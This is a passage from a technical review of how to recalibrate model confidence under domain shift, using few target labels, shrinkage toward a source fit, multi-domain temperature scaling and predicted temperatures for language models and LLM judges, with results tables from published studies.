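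| Temperature | Standard error of confidence | Average error of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Old one, fitted on the source | close to 0 | 0.20 |
| Refitted on 16 target labels | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Refitted on 50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Refitted on 250 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Even 16 labels cut the average error by more than half. The new temperature is worse than the old one only if at least 15 of the 16 predictions are right, which happens in about 3% of samples.

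The labels are less useful after a mild shift. If the old confidence is too high by $b$, refitting gives a lower expected squared error only when

$$n>\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{b^2}.$$

Six labels are enough for a bias of 20 points. It takes more than 21 labels for a bias of 10 points, more than 84 for 5 points, and more than 525 for 2 points. Refitting on 16 labels after a 5-point shift will usually make the confidence worse.

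### How many numbers to fit

Suppose half the predictions have a logit of 4 and the other half a logit of 2. Platt scaling fits two parameters to these two score values, so it normally reproduces the observed accuracy of each half. Each half has 8 of the 16 labels, which raises the standard error at an accuracy of 0.70 from 0.11 to 0.16. Temperature scaling uses all 16 labels to fit one parameter. A curve with five separately fitted bins would have about three labels per bin and a standard error of 0.26, which is larger than the old temperature's bias.

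By a standard statistical approximation, fitting $k$ numbers on $n$ labels adds about $k/(2n)$ to the expected log loss if the family of curves contains the right one. In the example, using the old temperature adds 0.15.

| Correction fitted on the target | Numbers fitted | 16 labels | 50 labels | 250 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Platt scaling | 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
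| Five separate bins | 5 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

With 16 labels, using five bins leads to about as much loss as keeping the old temperature. This approximation understates the loss from binning, because a bin with three labels has a 34% chance of containing only right answers. The bin's confidence is then set to 1, and the next wrong answer in it has an infinite log loss.

The approximation leaves out the error that remains when a family of corrections is too simple. With enough labels, Platt scaling beats temperature scaling wherever the correct curve needs an intercept. Regularisation can also make flexible corrections work on modest samples. The method that came first in the benchmark by Berta and colleagues was matrix scaling with a penalty that depended on the numbers of samples and classes.

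### Shrinking towards the source fit

A small sample can also produce an absurd fit. If the target accuracy is still 90%, all 16 predictions are right in almost one sample in five. The fitted temperature then falls towards zero, which pushes every confidence to 1.

Shrinkage prevents this by pulling the target fit towards the source fit. The engineer adds the average source loss to the target loss, with a weight of $m$:

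$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_\beta\Bigl[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\beta)+m\,\bar\ell_{\text{source}}(\beta)\Bigr],\qquad \beta=1/T.$$

The weight acts like $m$ extra labels from the source. With $m=0$ the result is the target fit, and as $m$ grows it approaches the source fit. The loss is convex in $1/T$, as Berta and colleagues note, so a simple search finds the minimum. When every logit is the same and $r$ of the $n$ target predictions are right, the fitted confidence is

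$$\frac{r+m\,c_s}{n+m},$$

where $c_s$ is the confidence under the old temperature. If all 16 predictions are right, $c_s=0.90$ and $m=16$, the confidence is 0.95 instead of 1.

The best weight depends on the size of the shift. The table gives the confidence's root-mean-square error, which combines bias and noise, for 16 target labels and a target accuracy of 0.70.

| Weight on the source, $m$ | Old confidence 5 points too high | Old confidence 20 points too high |
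|---|---|---|
| 0 (target fit only) | 0.115 | 0.115 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.115 |
| 84 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Source fit only | 0.050 | 0.200 |

A weight of 16 nearly halves the error after the mild shift and does not increase it after the severe one. The best weight is $0.21/b^2$, which is also the number of target labels at which a target fit and a source fit have equal error. Sixteen labels are too few to choose $m$ by trial and error. The engineer doesn't know $b$ either, but may be able to estimate its usual size from earlier shifts between known domains.

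Researchers have used the same idea to combine language-model judges. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, fits the three-number curve

$$q(p)=\sigma\bigl(a\log p+b\log(1-p)+c\bigr)$$

with a penalty on the distance from $(1,-1,0)$, the values that leave every probability unchanged. An engineer with an old source fit could put its values there instead. Li also weights each judge's vote by $\log\frac{r+1}{n-r+1}$, where $r$ is the number of right verdicts out of $n$. A judge with 4 right out of 4 gets a weight of 1.6 instead of infinity. One with 3 out of 4 gets 0.7, while one with 30 out of 40 gets 1.0, because more labels support the same accuracy.

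*DIAL* (2026) anchors a few human preference labels to an estimate from up to 21 language-model judges. With few human labels, the anchored estimate stayed accurate, while a fit on those labels alone often had no finite solution.

Shrinkage helps less when the amount of shrinkage must be estimated from the same small sample. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) tested a shrinkage factor that clinical researchers estimate by resampling their own data. In small samples the factor varied so much that most of the benefit disappeared, and the paper advises against using shrinkage as a reason to collect less data.

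### Sixteen labels in the judge audit

Afrin and Shihab compared source and target fits in their audit of language-model judges. The target fits used the 16 labelled answers from each target domain, and the tests used 24 other answers. The table covers the first eight judges and 448 transfers. It shows changes in the Brier score relative to the raw scores, and negative values are improvements.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | 95% interval | Harm rate | ECE |
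|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.393 |
| Platt, source | −0.052 | −0.149 to +0.005 | 0.34 | 0.371 |
| Temperature, source | −0.147 | −0.231 to −0.081 | 0.13 | 0.281 |
| Platt, 16 target labels | −0.136 | −0.227 to −0.056 | 0.12 | 0.257 |
| Temperature, 16 target labels | −0.171 | −0.254 to −0.097 | 0.09 | 0.254 |

The temperature fitted on target labels ranked first, but its interval overlaps heavily with that of the source-fitted temperature. The intervals for their harm rates also overlap (0.00 to 0.24 and 0.02 to 0.26). Still, the target-fitted temperature was always best or tied for best over ten splits of the questions and four versions of the prompt. On answers from another model, it again had the largest improvement (−0.155) and the lowest harm rate (0.05). These checks reused the same 320 questions, so they are weaker evidence than tests on new domains would be.

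The choice of correction mattered more than whether it was fitted on source or target labels. A source-fitted temperature did far better than source-fitted Platt scaling, and slightly better than Platt scaling fitted on target labels. Platt scaling's intercept is a likely reason. In 20% of the source fits, its slope fell almost to zero, so it gave nearly every answer the same probability, close to the source accuracy. That probability is badly wrong in a domain with a different accuracy. Temperature scaling has no intercept, and a temperature that is too high only moves the scores towards 0.5.

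Moving the scores towards 0.5 also accounts for most of the improvement. The raw Brier score averaged 0.414. The source-fitted temperature lowered the average to 0.267 and the target-fitted temperature lowered it to 0.243, while always predicting 0.5 would have scored 0.25. Recalibrating with sixteen labels therefore removed severe overconfidence but left probabilities hardly more useful than a constant.

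The remaining ECE of 0.254 overstates the miscalibration because the test set is small. With 24 test answers in four bins, even a perfectly calibrated judge that was right 70% of the time would have a measured ECE of about 0.15.

### Stronger judges and newer models

For stronger judges, the case for target labels is clearer. The table gives average Brier scores with Platt scaling.

| Judges | No correction | Fitted on the source | Fitted on 16 target labels |
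|---|---|---|---|
| 8 open models, 1.1 to 7 billion parameters | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.278 |
| 4 open models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

The source fit made the stronger judges worse on average, with a harm rate of 0.55 for the four open models. Their raw scores were better to begin with, so the fit had less overconfidence to remove and could do more damage by importing another domain's accuracy. Fitting on target labels improved Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 56 transfers, but it is only one judge, from 2025, and Afrin and Shihab call the trend suggestive.

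Labels also helped in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), which corrected LLM judges with 20 to 320 human labels. Both its own methods and plain logistic regression beat the raw judgments on log loss, calibration error and accuracy.

In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested newer judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The judges rated answers from 1 to 5, and 17 correction methods mapped their ratings to human ratings. Fourteen of the methods significantly improved on the raw ratings. The ranking of answers did not improve, and the median rank correlation with human ratings stayed at 0.494.

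Their preferred method adjusts the judge's ratings so that their distribution matches that of people's ratings. If 60% of the judge's ratings are 4 or lower and 60% of people's ratings are 3 or lower, the method changes every 4 from the judge to a 3. This corrects the overall pattern of ratings without checking that individual ratings are right. The full fits also used 70% of each dataset, or hundreds of human ratings, so the main results don't establish how well the method would work with only 16.

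An engineer can also put labelled examples in the prompt instead of fitting a curve, but this is less reliable. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), three labelled examples slightly improved the stated confidence of three models on school mathematics but worsened it on general-knowledge questions. Qwen3-8B's Brier score on those questions rose from 0.246 to 0.272. Feedback on the model's own confidence may work better than examples. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has the model state its confidence on practice questions, scores each statement with a proper scoring rule, and adds a summary of the model's past over- or underconfidence to later prompts. Average ECE fell by 58% across four models.

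A few hundred labels can be enough to train a replacement for the model. Iqbal and colleagues found that a classifier needed 100 to 250 training labels to become more accurate than the commercial model Jev at detecting hate speech. On one set of user requests, it needed 2,500 to 5,000, and on another it did not clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set.

### A video model that needed an intercept

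Sometimes a shift moves all of a model's scores in one direction but leaves their ranking mostly intact. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, trained a probe to predict whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The probe is a logistic regression on the frozen model's internal activations.

The probe was fitted on a dataset where 69% of the video clips contained the evidence, then applied to an outside benchmark, OVO-Bench, where 13% did. It still ranked clips fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.83 for a probe trained on the benchmark itself. But its average score was 0.94, and it classified 99% of the clips as containing the evidence. The ECE was 0.81, equal to the difference between the average score and the true share of 0.13.

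Temperature scaling could not fix this, because it leaves every score on the same side of 0.5. Ben-Ami and colleagues instead fitted only an intercept, using eight labelled target videos. (Eight videos contain about 750 clips on average, though clips from the same video are closely related.) The figures are accuracies.

| Target | Share ready | Old threshold | Intercept fitted on 8 videos | Best possible threshold | Always "not ready" |
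|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 0.13 | 0.138 | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.869 |
| Fine-grained Action | 0.27 | 0.576 | 0.728 | 0.731 | 0.727 |
| NExT-GQA | 0.20 | 0.674 | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.803 |
| ActivityNet | 0.19 | 0.472 | 0.810 | 0.815 | 0.815 |

Across seven targets where the share of ready clips had changed, labels from the eight videos closed 92.7% of the accuracy gap between the old threshold and the best possible one. On OVO-Bench, always answering "not ready" (last column) was slightly more accurate than even the best threshold, so the labels mainly stopped the probe from calling everything ready. Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, so these results don't show how well calibrated the repaired scores were.

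On five other targets, half the clips were ready and the old threshold was already within 0.8 percentage points of the best one. Refitting on the same eight videos slightly lowered accuracy on these targets because the noise in the new fit was larger than the bias it removed. An engineer needs some idea of the target's class frequencies to know which case applies.

### Choosing which cases to label

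Random sampling is the simplest way to choose which cases to label, but an engineer who knows something about the inputs can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. In the earlier example, 30% of target inputs are easy and the model is right on 95% of them, while 70% are hard and it is right on 60%. With 16 random labels, the standard error of the estimated accuracy is 0.114. Results vary more on hard inputs, so it helps to label more of those than random sampling would. Labelling 13 hard inputs and 3 easy ones reduces the standard error to 0.102, about the same as 20 random labels.

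The engineer must then weight the two groups by their true shares, 0.7 and 0.3. Without these weights, the extra hard cases would make the model look less accurate than it is. Labelling only hard cases would give an accuracy estimate of 0.60 instead of 0.705.

*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) proposed "active calibration", which selects whether to use each new label to train the model or to calibrate it. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) estimates the calibration error at each unlabelled input and requests labels first where that error is largest, then where the model is least certain. These labels are used for training, and an engineer who used them to fit a temperature would still have to correct for how they were selected.

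*Metric Match* (2026) has a goal closer to recalibration. It uses scores from several judge models to choose which texts people should annotate, so that a fixed number of annotations gives an accurate estimate of how well one judge agrees with people.

Labels must also cover every class if the correction differs by class. Han and colleagues find that prediction sets that must work for each class need a minimum number of target labels to be informative at all, and a higher minimum to be accurate.

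### Pooling labels from several sites

Hospitals with a handful of patients each could fit a much better temperature together, but they may not be allowed to share records. In 2020, Luo and colleagues proposed a way to pool the labels under differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one patient's record changes the probability of any shared result by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. A smaller $\epsilon$ means stricter privacy.

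Their method, accuracy temperature scaling, chooses the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy. Ordinary temperature scaling imposes the same condition but weights each prediction by its logit. Dropping the weights limits how much one patient can affect the result. The search works as follows:

1. A central party proposes a temperature.
2. Each hospital adds up, over its patients, 1 for a right prediction or 0 for a wrong one, minus the confidence at that temperature.
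3. Each hospital adds random noise to its total and sends only the noisy number.
4. The central party averages the numbers and narrows the range of temperatures. It repeats the steps, five times in the published tests.

The noise has a scale of $6/\epsilon$ for five repetitions. With $\epsilon=1$ and 16 patients, its standard deviation is 0.53 per patient, much larger than the hospital's own sampling error of 0.11. Averaging over many hospitals reduces both. In the logit-4 example, pooling about 23 hospitals is enough to be more precise than using one hospital's own labels. With $\epsilon=0.1$, it would take more than 2,000 hospitals.

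The tests used corrupted images divided among simulated sites. The figures are median ECE over many combinations of corruption, number of sites, labels per site and $\epsilon$.

| Correction | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.134 | 0.272 | 0.219 |
| Temperature from one site's labels | 0.066 | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| Ordinary temperature scaling, pooled | 0.060 | 0.158 | 0.116 |
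| Accuracy temperature scaling, pooled | 0.029 | 0.089 | 0.084 |

On CIFAR-100, pooling with ordinary temperature scaling was worse than using one site alone, because it required more noise. Luo and colleagues also found that a site did better alone when privacy requirements were very strict or when it had many labels. The simulated sites in each test had the same kind of corruption, so one temperature suited them all. Real hospitals may differ in their patients and equipment, and a pooled temperature could then be right on average but wrong at each hospital.

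## Calibrating across many known domains

An engineer with no target data may still have labelled data from several other domains, such as hospitals that already use the model. The simplest approach is to pool this data and fit one temperature. The alternative is to calibrate the model on each domain separately, in the hope that a correction that works on many known domains will also work on a new one.

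### How pooling hides errors

Suppose a diagnostic model gives every prediction a logit of 4. It is right 90% of the time at hospital A and 70% of the time at hospital B, and each hospital supplies half of the data.

| Data | Accuracy | Confidence with one temperature (2.89) | Error | Temperature fitted on this data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 points too low | 1.82 |
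| Hospital B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 10 points too high | 4.72 |
| Pooled | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 2.89 |

The pooled ECE is zero, and collecting more pooled data would not reveal the errors. Averaging the two hospitals' separate ECEs gives 0.10. The problem also shows up in log loss, a proper score, but the difference is small. Using a separate temperature for each hospital lowers the pooled log loss from 0.500 to 0.468.

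Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, demonstrated the effect on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five severities. They treated each corruption at each severity as a domain and the clean images as another, for a total of 76. They then fitted one temperature on pooled data from the clean images and the mildest and most severe versions of each corruption, 31 domains in all. The figures are ECE in per cent on new images from the same 31 domains.

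| Network | Pooled, no correction | Pooled, one temperature | Average per domain, no correction | Average per domain, one temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| BiT-M-R50 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The second network looked almost perfectly calibrated before any correction, because its errors on different domains cancelled out.

Sampling noise exaggerates the contrast. Each domain had about 5,000 test images sorted into 100 bins. If confidences were spread evenly over the bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 4%. But much of the miscalibration was real. With one temperature, the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which is calculated without bins, averaged 4.7 percentage points per domain for ResNet-50 and 6.2 for BiT-M-R50.

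Language models have the same problem. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (Li, Khandelwal and Guu, 2024) gives an example with five MMLU subjects. The model's ECE was 0.02 on the combined questions but higher on every subject separately, and 250% higher on virology. Even a small correction can lower pooled ECE while raising it in some domains, as temperatures between 1.02 and 1.11 did in *Chinese Decision*.

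### Multi-domain temperature scaling

Yu and colleagues' method predicts a separate temperature for each input:

1. Fit a temperature $\hat T_k$ on the labelled data from each known domain $k$.
2. Run every input through the network and record its features $\Psi(x)$, the numbers that the last hidden layer passes to the final classifier. Give each input its domain's temperature as a label, and fit a linear regression from features to temperatures:

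$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_k\sum_i\bigl(\theta\cdot\Psi(x_{i,k})-\hat T_k\bigr)^2.$$

3. For a new input, compute $\hat\theta\cdot\Psi(x)$ and divide the logits by the result.

The new input needs no domain label. Its predicted class stays the same as long as the predicted temperature is positive. A linear regression can predict a temperature of zero or below, so an engineer should set a positive minimum.

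In the hospital example, suppose one feature, blur, is 0 for every image from A and 1 for every image from B. The regression gives a temperature of $1.82+2.90\times\text{blur}$, so the model's confidence is 0.90 on sharp images and 0.70 on blurred ones. If a third hospital has a mixture of these two kinds of image, the model is calibrated there too, without any new labels.

A model that is calibrated on each of several domains is also calibrated on any mixture of them. If 80% of the predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right in each domain, then 80% are right in the mixture. A model that is calibrated only on the pooled data may not be calibrated when the domains are mixed in different proportions.

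The main tests used domains held out from fitting the temperatures. The figures are average ECE per domain, in per cent, for ResNet-50.

| Data | Known domains | Unseen domains | No correction | One temperature | Multi-domain scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 31 | 45 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Microscope images of cells, by experiment | 4 | 14 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| Photographs of landmarks, by contributor | 30 | 14 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

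The gain was largest on the cell images, where four known experiments were enough to reduce calibration error by more than half compared with a single temperature. The ImageNet-C test was relatively easy because the unseen domains had severities between the mildest and most severe known domains. Yu and colleagues did not fit temperatures on labels from the unseen domains, so it is unknown how much of the improvement possible with those labels their method achieved.

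The method beat a single temperature on more than half of the unseen domains in each dataset and was slightly worse on the rest. It helped most where the single temperature did badly. More flexible regressions performed about as well as the linear one.

### What calibration on every domain implies

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, explain why calibration on known domains might carry over to new ones that are not mixtures of them. They call a classifier $f$ invariant if a given score means the same thing in every domain. For any two known domains $i$ and $j$,

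$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=s,\ \text{domain }i]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)=s,\ \text{domain }j].$$

If the classifier is calibrated on every domain, both sides equal $s$, so the classifier is invariant. Conversely, for any invariant classifier there is a single correction that calibrates it on all the known domains without raising its mean squared error on any of them.

An invariant classifier doesn't rely on spurious features, which are features whose relation to the label varies between domains. In Wald and colleagues' lung cancer example, signs of infection on an X-ray are a symptom that appears in the same way at every hospital. Marks that technicians put on the X-ray may also be correlated with cancer, but this correlation can differ between hospitals.

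Suppose the label is 1 for half the patients in every domain, and a classifier can use either of two clues.

| Clue | Correct in domain 1 | Correct in domain 2 | Correct in a new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Technician's mark | 90% | 80% | 10% |

A classifier that uses only the mark is calibrated on the pooled data if its confidence is always 0.85. But it is then underconfident by 5 points in domain 1 and overconfident by 5 points in domain 2, and no single confidence is calibrated in both. In the new domain, its accuracy is only 10%. A classifier that uses only the symptom is calibrated in every domain with a confidence of 0.75. Requiring calibration on each known domain therefore rules out the mark classifier, which is more accurate on the known domains but fails in the new one.

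### How many domains, and how varied

Two domains are enough in this example because it has only one spurious feature. With several spurious features, a classifier may be able to combine them so that their effects cancel in every known domain but not in a new one.

Wald and colleagues work out how many domains prevent this in a simple model. The label is binary, with the same class frequencies in every domain. Within each class the features have a normal distribution, and only the spurious features' means and covariances change between domains. For a linear classifier, let $m_i$ be the difference between the two classes' average linear scores in domain $i$, and $v_i$ the variance of the scores within a class. The log-odds of the label then rise with the linear score at a rate of

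$$\frac{m_i}{v_i}.$$

Calibration on every domain requires this ratio to be the same in all of them. Ignoring the spurious features always satisfies this requirement, and each additional domain rules out more of the alternatives. By the theorem, a linear classifier that is calibrated on more than $2d$ sufficiently varied domains, where $d$ is the number of spurious features, must give all of those features a weight of zero. It is then also calibrated on every new domain of this kind. With ten spurious features, the theorem requires at least 21 domains.

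The variety matters as much as the number. Let $\mu_i$ be the difference between the spurious features' class means in domain $i$, and $\Sigma_i$ their covariance matrix. For every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors

$$\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma_i x+\mu_i\\ 1\end{pmatrix}$$

must together span $d+1$ dimensions. Twenty hospitals whose technicians mark X-rays in the same way count as only one domain here. Domains with randomly chosen means and covariances would almost certainly meet the condition, but real hospitals may share equipment and habits.

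A second theorem covers linear regression where some features cause the outcome and their distribution changes between domains. It requires more than $\max(d_c+2,\ d)$ domains, where $d_c$ is the number of causal features.

Both theorems assume that data is unlimited and that the domain does not directly affect the label. A neural network may have hundreds of features, while an engineer often has fewer than ten domains. Wald and colleagues therefore treat the theorems as motivation for calibrating on every domain, not as a full justification. Calibration alone is also not enough, because constant predictions can be calibrated on every domain.

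"On Calibration and Out-of-Domain Generalization" tests two ways to calibrate a model on each domain. Robust isotonic regression adjusts the scores of a finished model to minimise the squared error on the worst domain. Calibration loss over environments (CLOvE) retrains the top layers with a penalty for miscalibration on each domain. The figures show percentage accuracy on unseen domains for models with ordinary training.

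| Data | Original | Isotonic regression on pooled data | Robust isotonic regression | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, worst region | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |

Robust regression did no better than pooling on the tissue slides, where results also varied widely between training runs (standard deviation of 5 to 14 points). These figures measure accuracy, so they are better evidence for the claim about spurious features than for any claim about calibration on a new domain.

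### Calibrating on domains outside the training data

A classifier is usually more accurate on new examples from its training domains than on examples from other domains. Temperatures fitted on the training domains may therefore all be too low for a new domain.

In *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained the classifier on some domains, calibrated it on others and tested it on a third group. Their method sorts the calibration inputs into eight or nine clusters by their features and fits a temperature for each cluster. A target input gets the temperature of the nearest cluster, or one that a regression predicts from its features. The table shows the share recovered, using a temperature fitted on the training domains as the baseline.

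| Correction | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| One temperature for all calibration domains | 56% | 61% |
| Temperature of the nearest cluster | 53% | 70% |
| Temperature from the regression | 54% | 51% |
| Average of the three | 60% | 69% |

Most of the improvement came from using new domains for calibration, since a single temperature fitted on them did almost as well as the more complicated methods.

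*Consistency-Guided Temperature Scaling Using Style and Content Information for Out-of-Domain Calibration* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested the opposite arrangement, in which a classifier is trained on three domains, calibrated on other examples from the same three, and evaluated on a fourth. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a single temperature gave an average ECE of 9.1%. Multi-domain scaling gave 9.5% and the nearest-cluster method 8.8%, while a temperature fitted on target labels gave 3.6%. Multi-domain scaling probably didn't help because none of the known domains needed a temperature as high as the new one did, so its regression had no examples of such a high temperature to learn from.

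Choi and colleagues propose consistency-guided scaling, which creates harder examples from the known domains. It replaces an image's style, meaning the average and spread of its early-layer features, with that of another image from these domains. It also swaps content between images of the same class. The method then chooses the temperature that minimises the usual log loss plus a penalty for differences between the original and altered predictions. If predictions change substantially under these alterations, the penalty tends to raise the temperature.

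The method recovered 87% of the gap on PACS, and 75%, 72% and 21% on three other datasets. But it still fits only one temperature, which can be too high for an easy target. When the target was photographs, which the network had already seen in pre-training, the method raised the ECE from 1.0% to 8.6%.

### Inferring a domain from a few questions

People often ask a language model several questions on one subject, and those questions can reveal the domain even without labelled answers. Li, Khandelwal and Guu use this idea in their few-shot recalibrator, a second language model that takes 20 unlabelled questions and predicts how reliable the main model's confidence is on similar questions.

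The recalibrator outputs a precision curve, which gives the share of correct answers among those above each confidence threshold. Li and colleagues built 20,000 artificial domains by mixing labelled ones in random proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history. They computed the true precision curve for each mixture and trained the recalibrator to predict it at ten thresholds. The training loss penalised overestimates five times as heavily as underestimates.

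The engineer then converts the curve to ordinary confidences. Suppose the main model answers 60 questions with confidence above 0.8, and 30 of these with confidence above 0.9. If the predicted precision is 0.85 above the lower threshold and 0.90 above the higher one, the expected numbers of correct answers are 51 and 27. The 30 answers between the thresholds should therefore include 24 correct ones, which gives them a corrected confidence of 24/30, or 0.80.

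The table gives average ECE over 2,000 new mixtures. XNLI is a dataset in 15 languages for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The oracle is the true precision curve of each mixture.

| Correction | MMLU, PaLM 2 | MMLU, LLaMA-65B | XNLI, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One temperature for all domains | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.057 |
| Temperature fitted on 20 labels | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.094 |
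| Few-shot recalibrator | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.045 |
| Oracle | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

The recalibrator closed between 19% and 30% of the gap between a single temperature and the oracle. The oracle is a full curve, which can correct more errors than a temperature can, so the gap is wider than it would be with a temperature as the oracle. The comparison with a temperature fitted to 20 labels is also unfair to that method, because Li and colleagues chose the temperature by minimising ECE, which is mostly noise on 20 examples. Minimising log loss would probably have given a better temperature.

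The curve was more useful for choosing when to trust an answer. For PaLM 2 on MMLU, Li and colleagues looked for a confidence threshold above which at least 90% of answers would be right. The recalibrator's threshold met this target on 85% of mixtures, compared with 64% for the pooled curve's threshold, but it kept fewer of the right answers (80% compared with 88%).

Most of these tests used new mixtures of familiar subjects. Li and colleagues also held out 10 of XNLI's 150 domains, each a combination of language and genre. On mixtures of the held-out domains, the recalibrator met the 90% target 74% of the time, compared with 63% for the pooled curve. This tests novelty only mildly, because the training data probably included the same languages and genres in other combinations.

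### Thermometer: predicting a temperature for a new task

Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, predict a single temperature for each new task. Their method trains a small network $\psi$ that reads the language model's internal features $\phi(x)$ for a prompt and outputs a positive number. The task's temperature is the average over $N$ unlabelled prompts:

$$\hat T=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi(\phi(x_n)).$$

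Each training step picks a known task, computes this average for a batch of its prompts, and adjusts $\psi$ to lower the log loss of the labelled answers at that temperature. A mild penalty discourages extreme temperatures. The method learns directly which temperatures give a low loss, whereas multi-domain temperature scaling first fits a separate temperature for each task.

For free-form answers, Shen and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was correct, then calibrated the probability it assigned to "Yes". The figures are average ECE for LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on tasks left out of training.

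| Test | No correction | One temperature from the other tasks | Thermometer | Temperature fitted on the task's labels | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 0.260 | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.062 | 72% |
| MRQA, 6 sets of free-form questions | 0.127 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.029 | 14% |

On MMLU, Thermometer improved on the uncorrected model in all 57 subjects. It also recovered 69% of the gap in log loss, so the gain wasn't just a product of how ECE is measured. On 23 more varied tasks from BIG-bench, the difference between its average result and that of using one temperature was within the noise.

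The number of known tasks may explain part of this difference. Each MMLU test used 56 other exam subjects for training, all in the same format, while the MRQA test used only six training datasets in varied styles. When Shen and colleagues reduced the number of training subjects on MMLU, calibration was much worse with five than with ten and continued to improve slowly up to 56.

Thermometer also beat a temperature fitted on the new subject's own labels when fewer than about 30 were available. An engineer with many similar labelled tasks may therefore get better calibration by predicting the temperature than by fitting it on 16 new labels. This comparison comes from MMLU, where the method worked best. A network trained on the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

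### Later tests on language models

The language models in these two studies date from 2023 or earlier. Later work has mostly tested whether a correction fitted on one dataset transfers to another, with mixed results.

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) predicts a temperature for every token. The method was trained on general instructions unrelated to the three tests, yet it improved ECE and Brier scores by 10% to 50% over the next best method for two chat models. Shen and colleagues had found that averaging the temperature over a task worked slightly better than using a separate one for each prompt, so it remains unclear whether to set the temperature per token, prompt or task.

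*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) fitted a calibrator for conversations on TriviaQA and applied it to two other question sets. Changing the dataset had only a marginal effect, and the calibrator still did much better than Platt scaling. All three datasets consist of short factual questions, so the shift was probably modest.

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) fitted temperatures on synthetic questions, but they did not transfer to other data. Temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.188 to 0.033 on held-out synthetic multiple-choice questions. On a public dataset in which the model chose among four user intents, the same approach raised log loss from 0.123 to 0.232. The paper therefore fits a separate temperature for each domain.

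### A target unlike every known domain

Yu and colleagues prove a bound that shows what limits all of these methods. Let $\varepsilon_k$ measure how far a correction is from the best one for known domain $k$, and let $\alpha_k$ be the proportions of the mixture of known domains that best matches the target. Then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{target}}\le\sum_k\alpha_k\varepsilon_k+\tfrac12 d+\lambda+\text{sampling error}.$$

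Calibrating on every known domain reduces the sum but does not change the distance $d$ between the target's inputs and the best mixture, or $\lambda$, which is large when no single correction suits both the mixture and the target. Engineers can estimate $d$ from unlabelled target inputs, but they need target labels to estimate $\lambda$.

In the hospital example, suppose a new hospital's images have a blur of 2, beyond anything at A or B. The regression predicts a temperature of 7.62 and a confidence of 0.63.

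| True accuracy at the new hospital | Error with one temperature (confidence 0.80) | Error with predicted temperature (confidence 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, because blur keeps making diagnosis harder | 30 points too high | 13 points too high |
| 0.90, because a different kind of blur does no harm | 10 points too low | 27 points too low |

Nothing in the known domains shows which row applies.

Yu and colleagues tested extrapolation by fitting on clean images and ImageNet-C severities 1 to 4, then evaluating on severity 5. The figures are average ECE per domain, in per cent.

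| Network | No correction | One temperature | Multi-domain scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| BiT-M-R50 | 9.1 | 11.0 | 7.7 |
| ViT-Base | 7.0 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 8.3 |

Using a single temperature worsened calibration for three of the four networks. Multi-domain scaling harmed only EfficientNet-b1, possibly because its training on altered images had made it unusually robust to severe corruption. The test corruptions differed from those in the known domains only in severity.

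Gong and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they arranged DomainNet's six styles by realism. With the nearest-cluster method, the ECE was 3.0% for sketches, in the middle of the range, but 8.1% for quick drawings and 9.4% for photographs, at the two ends.

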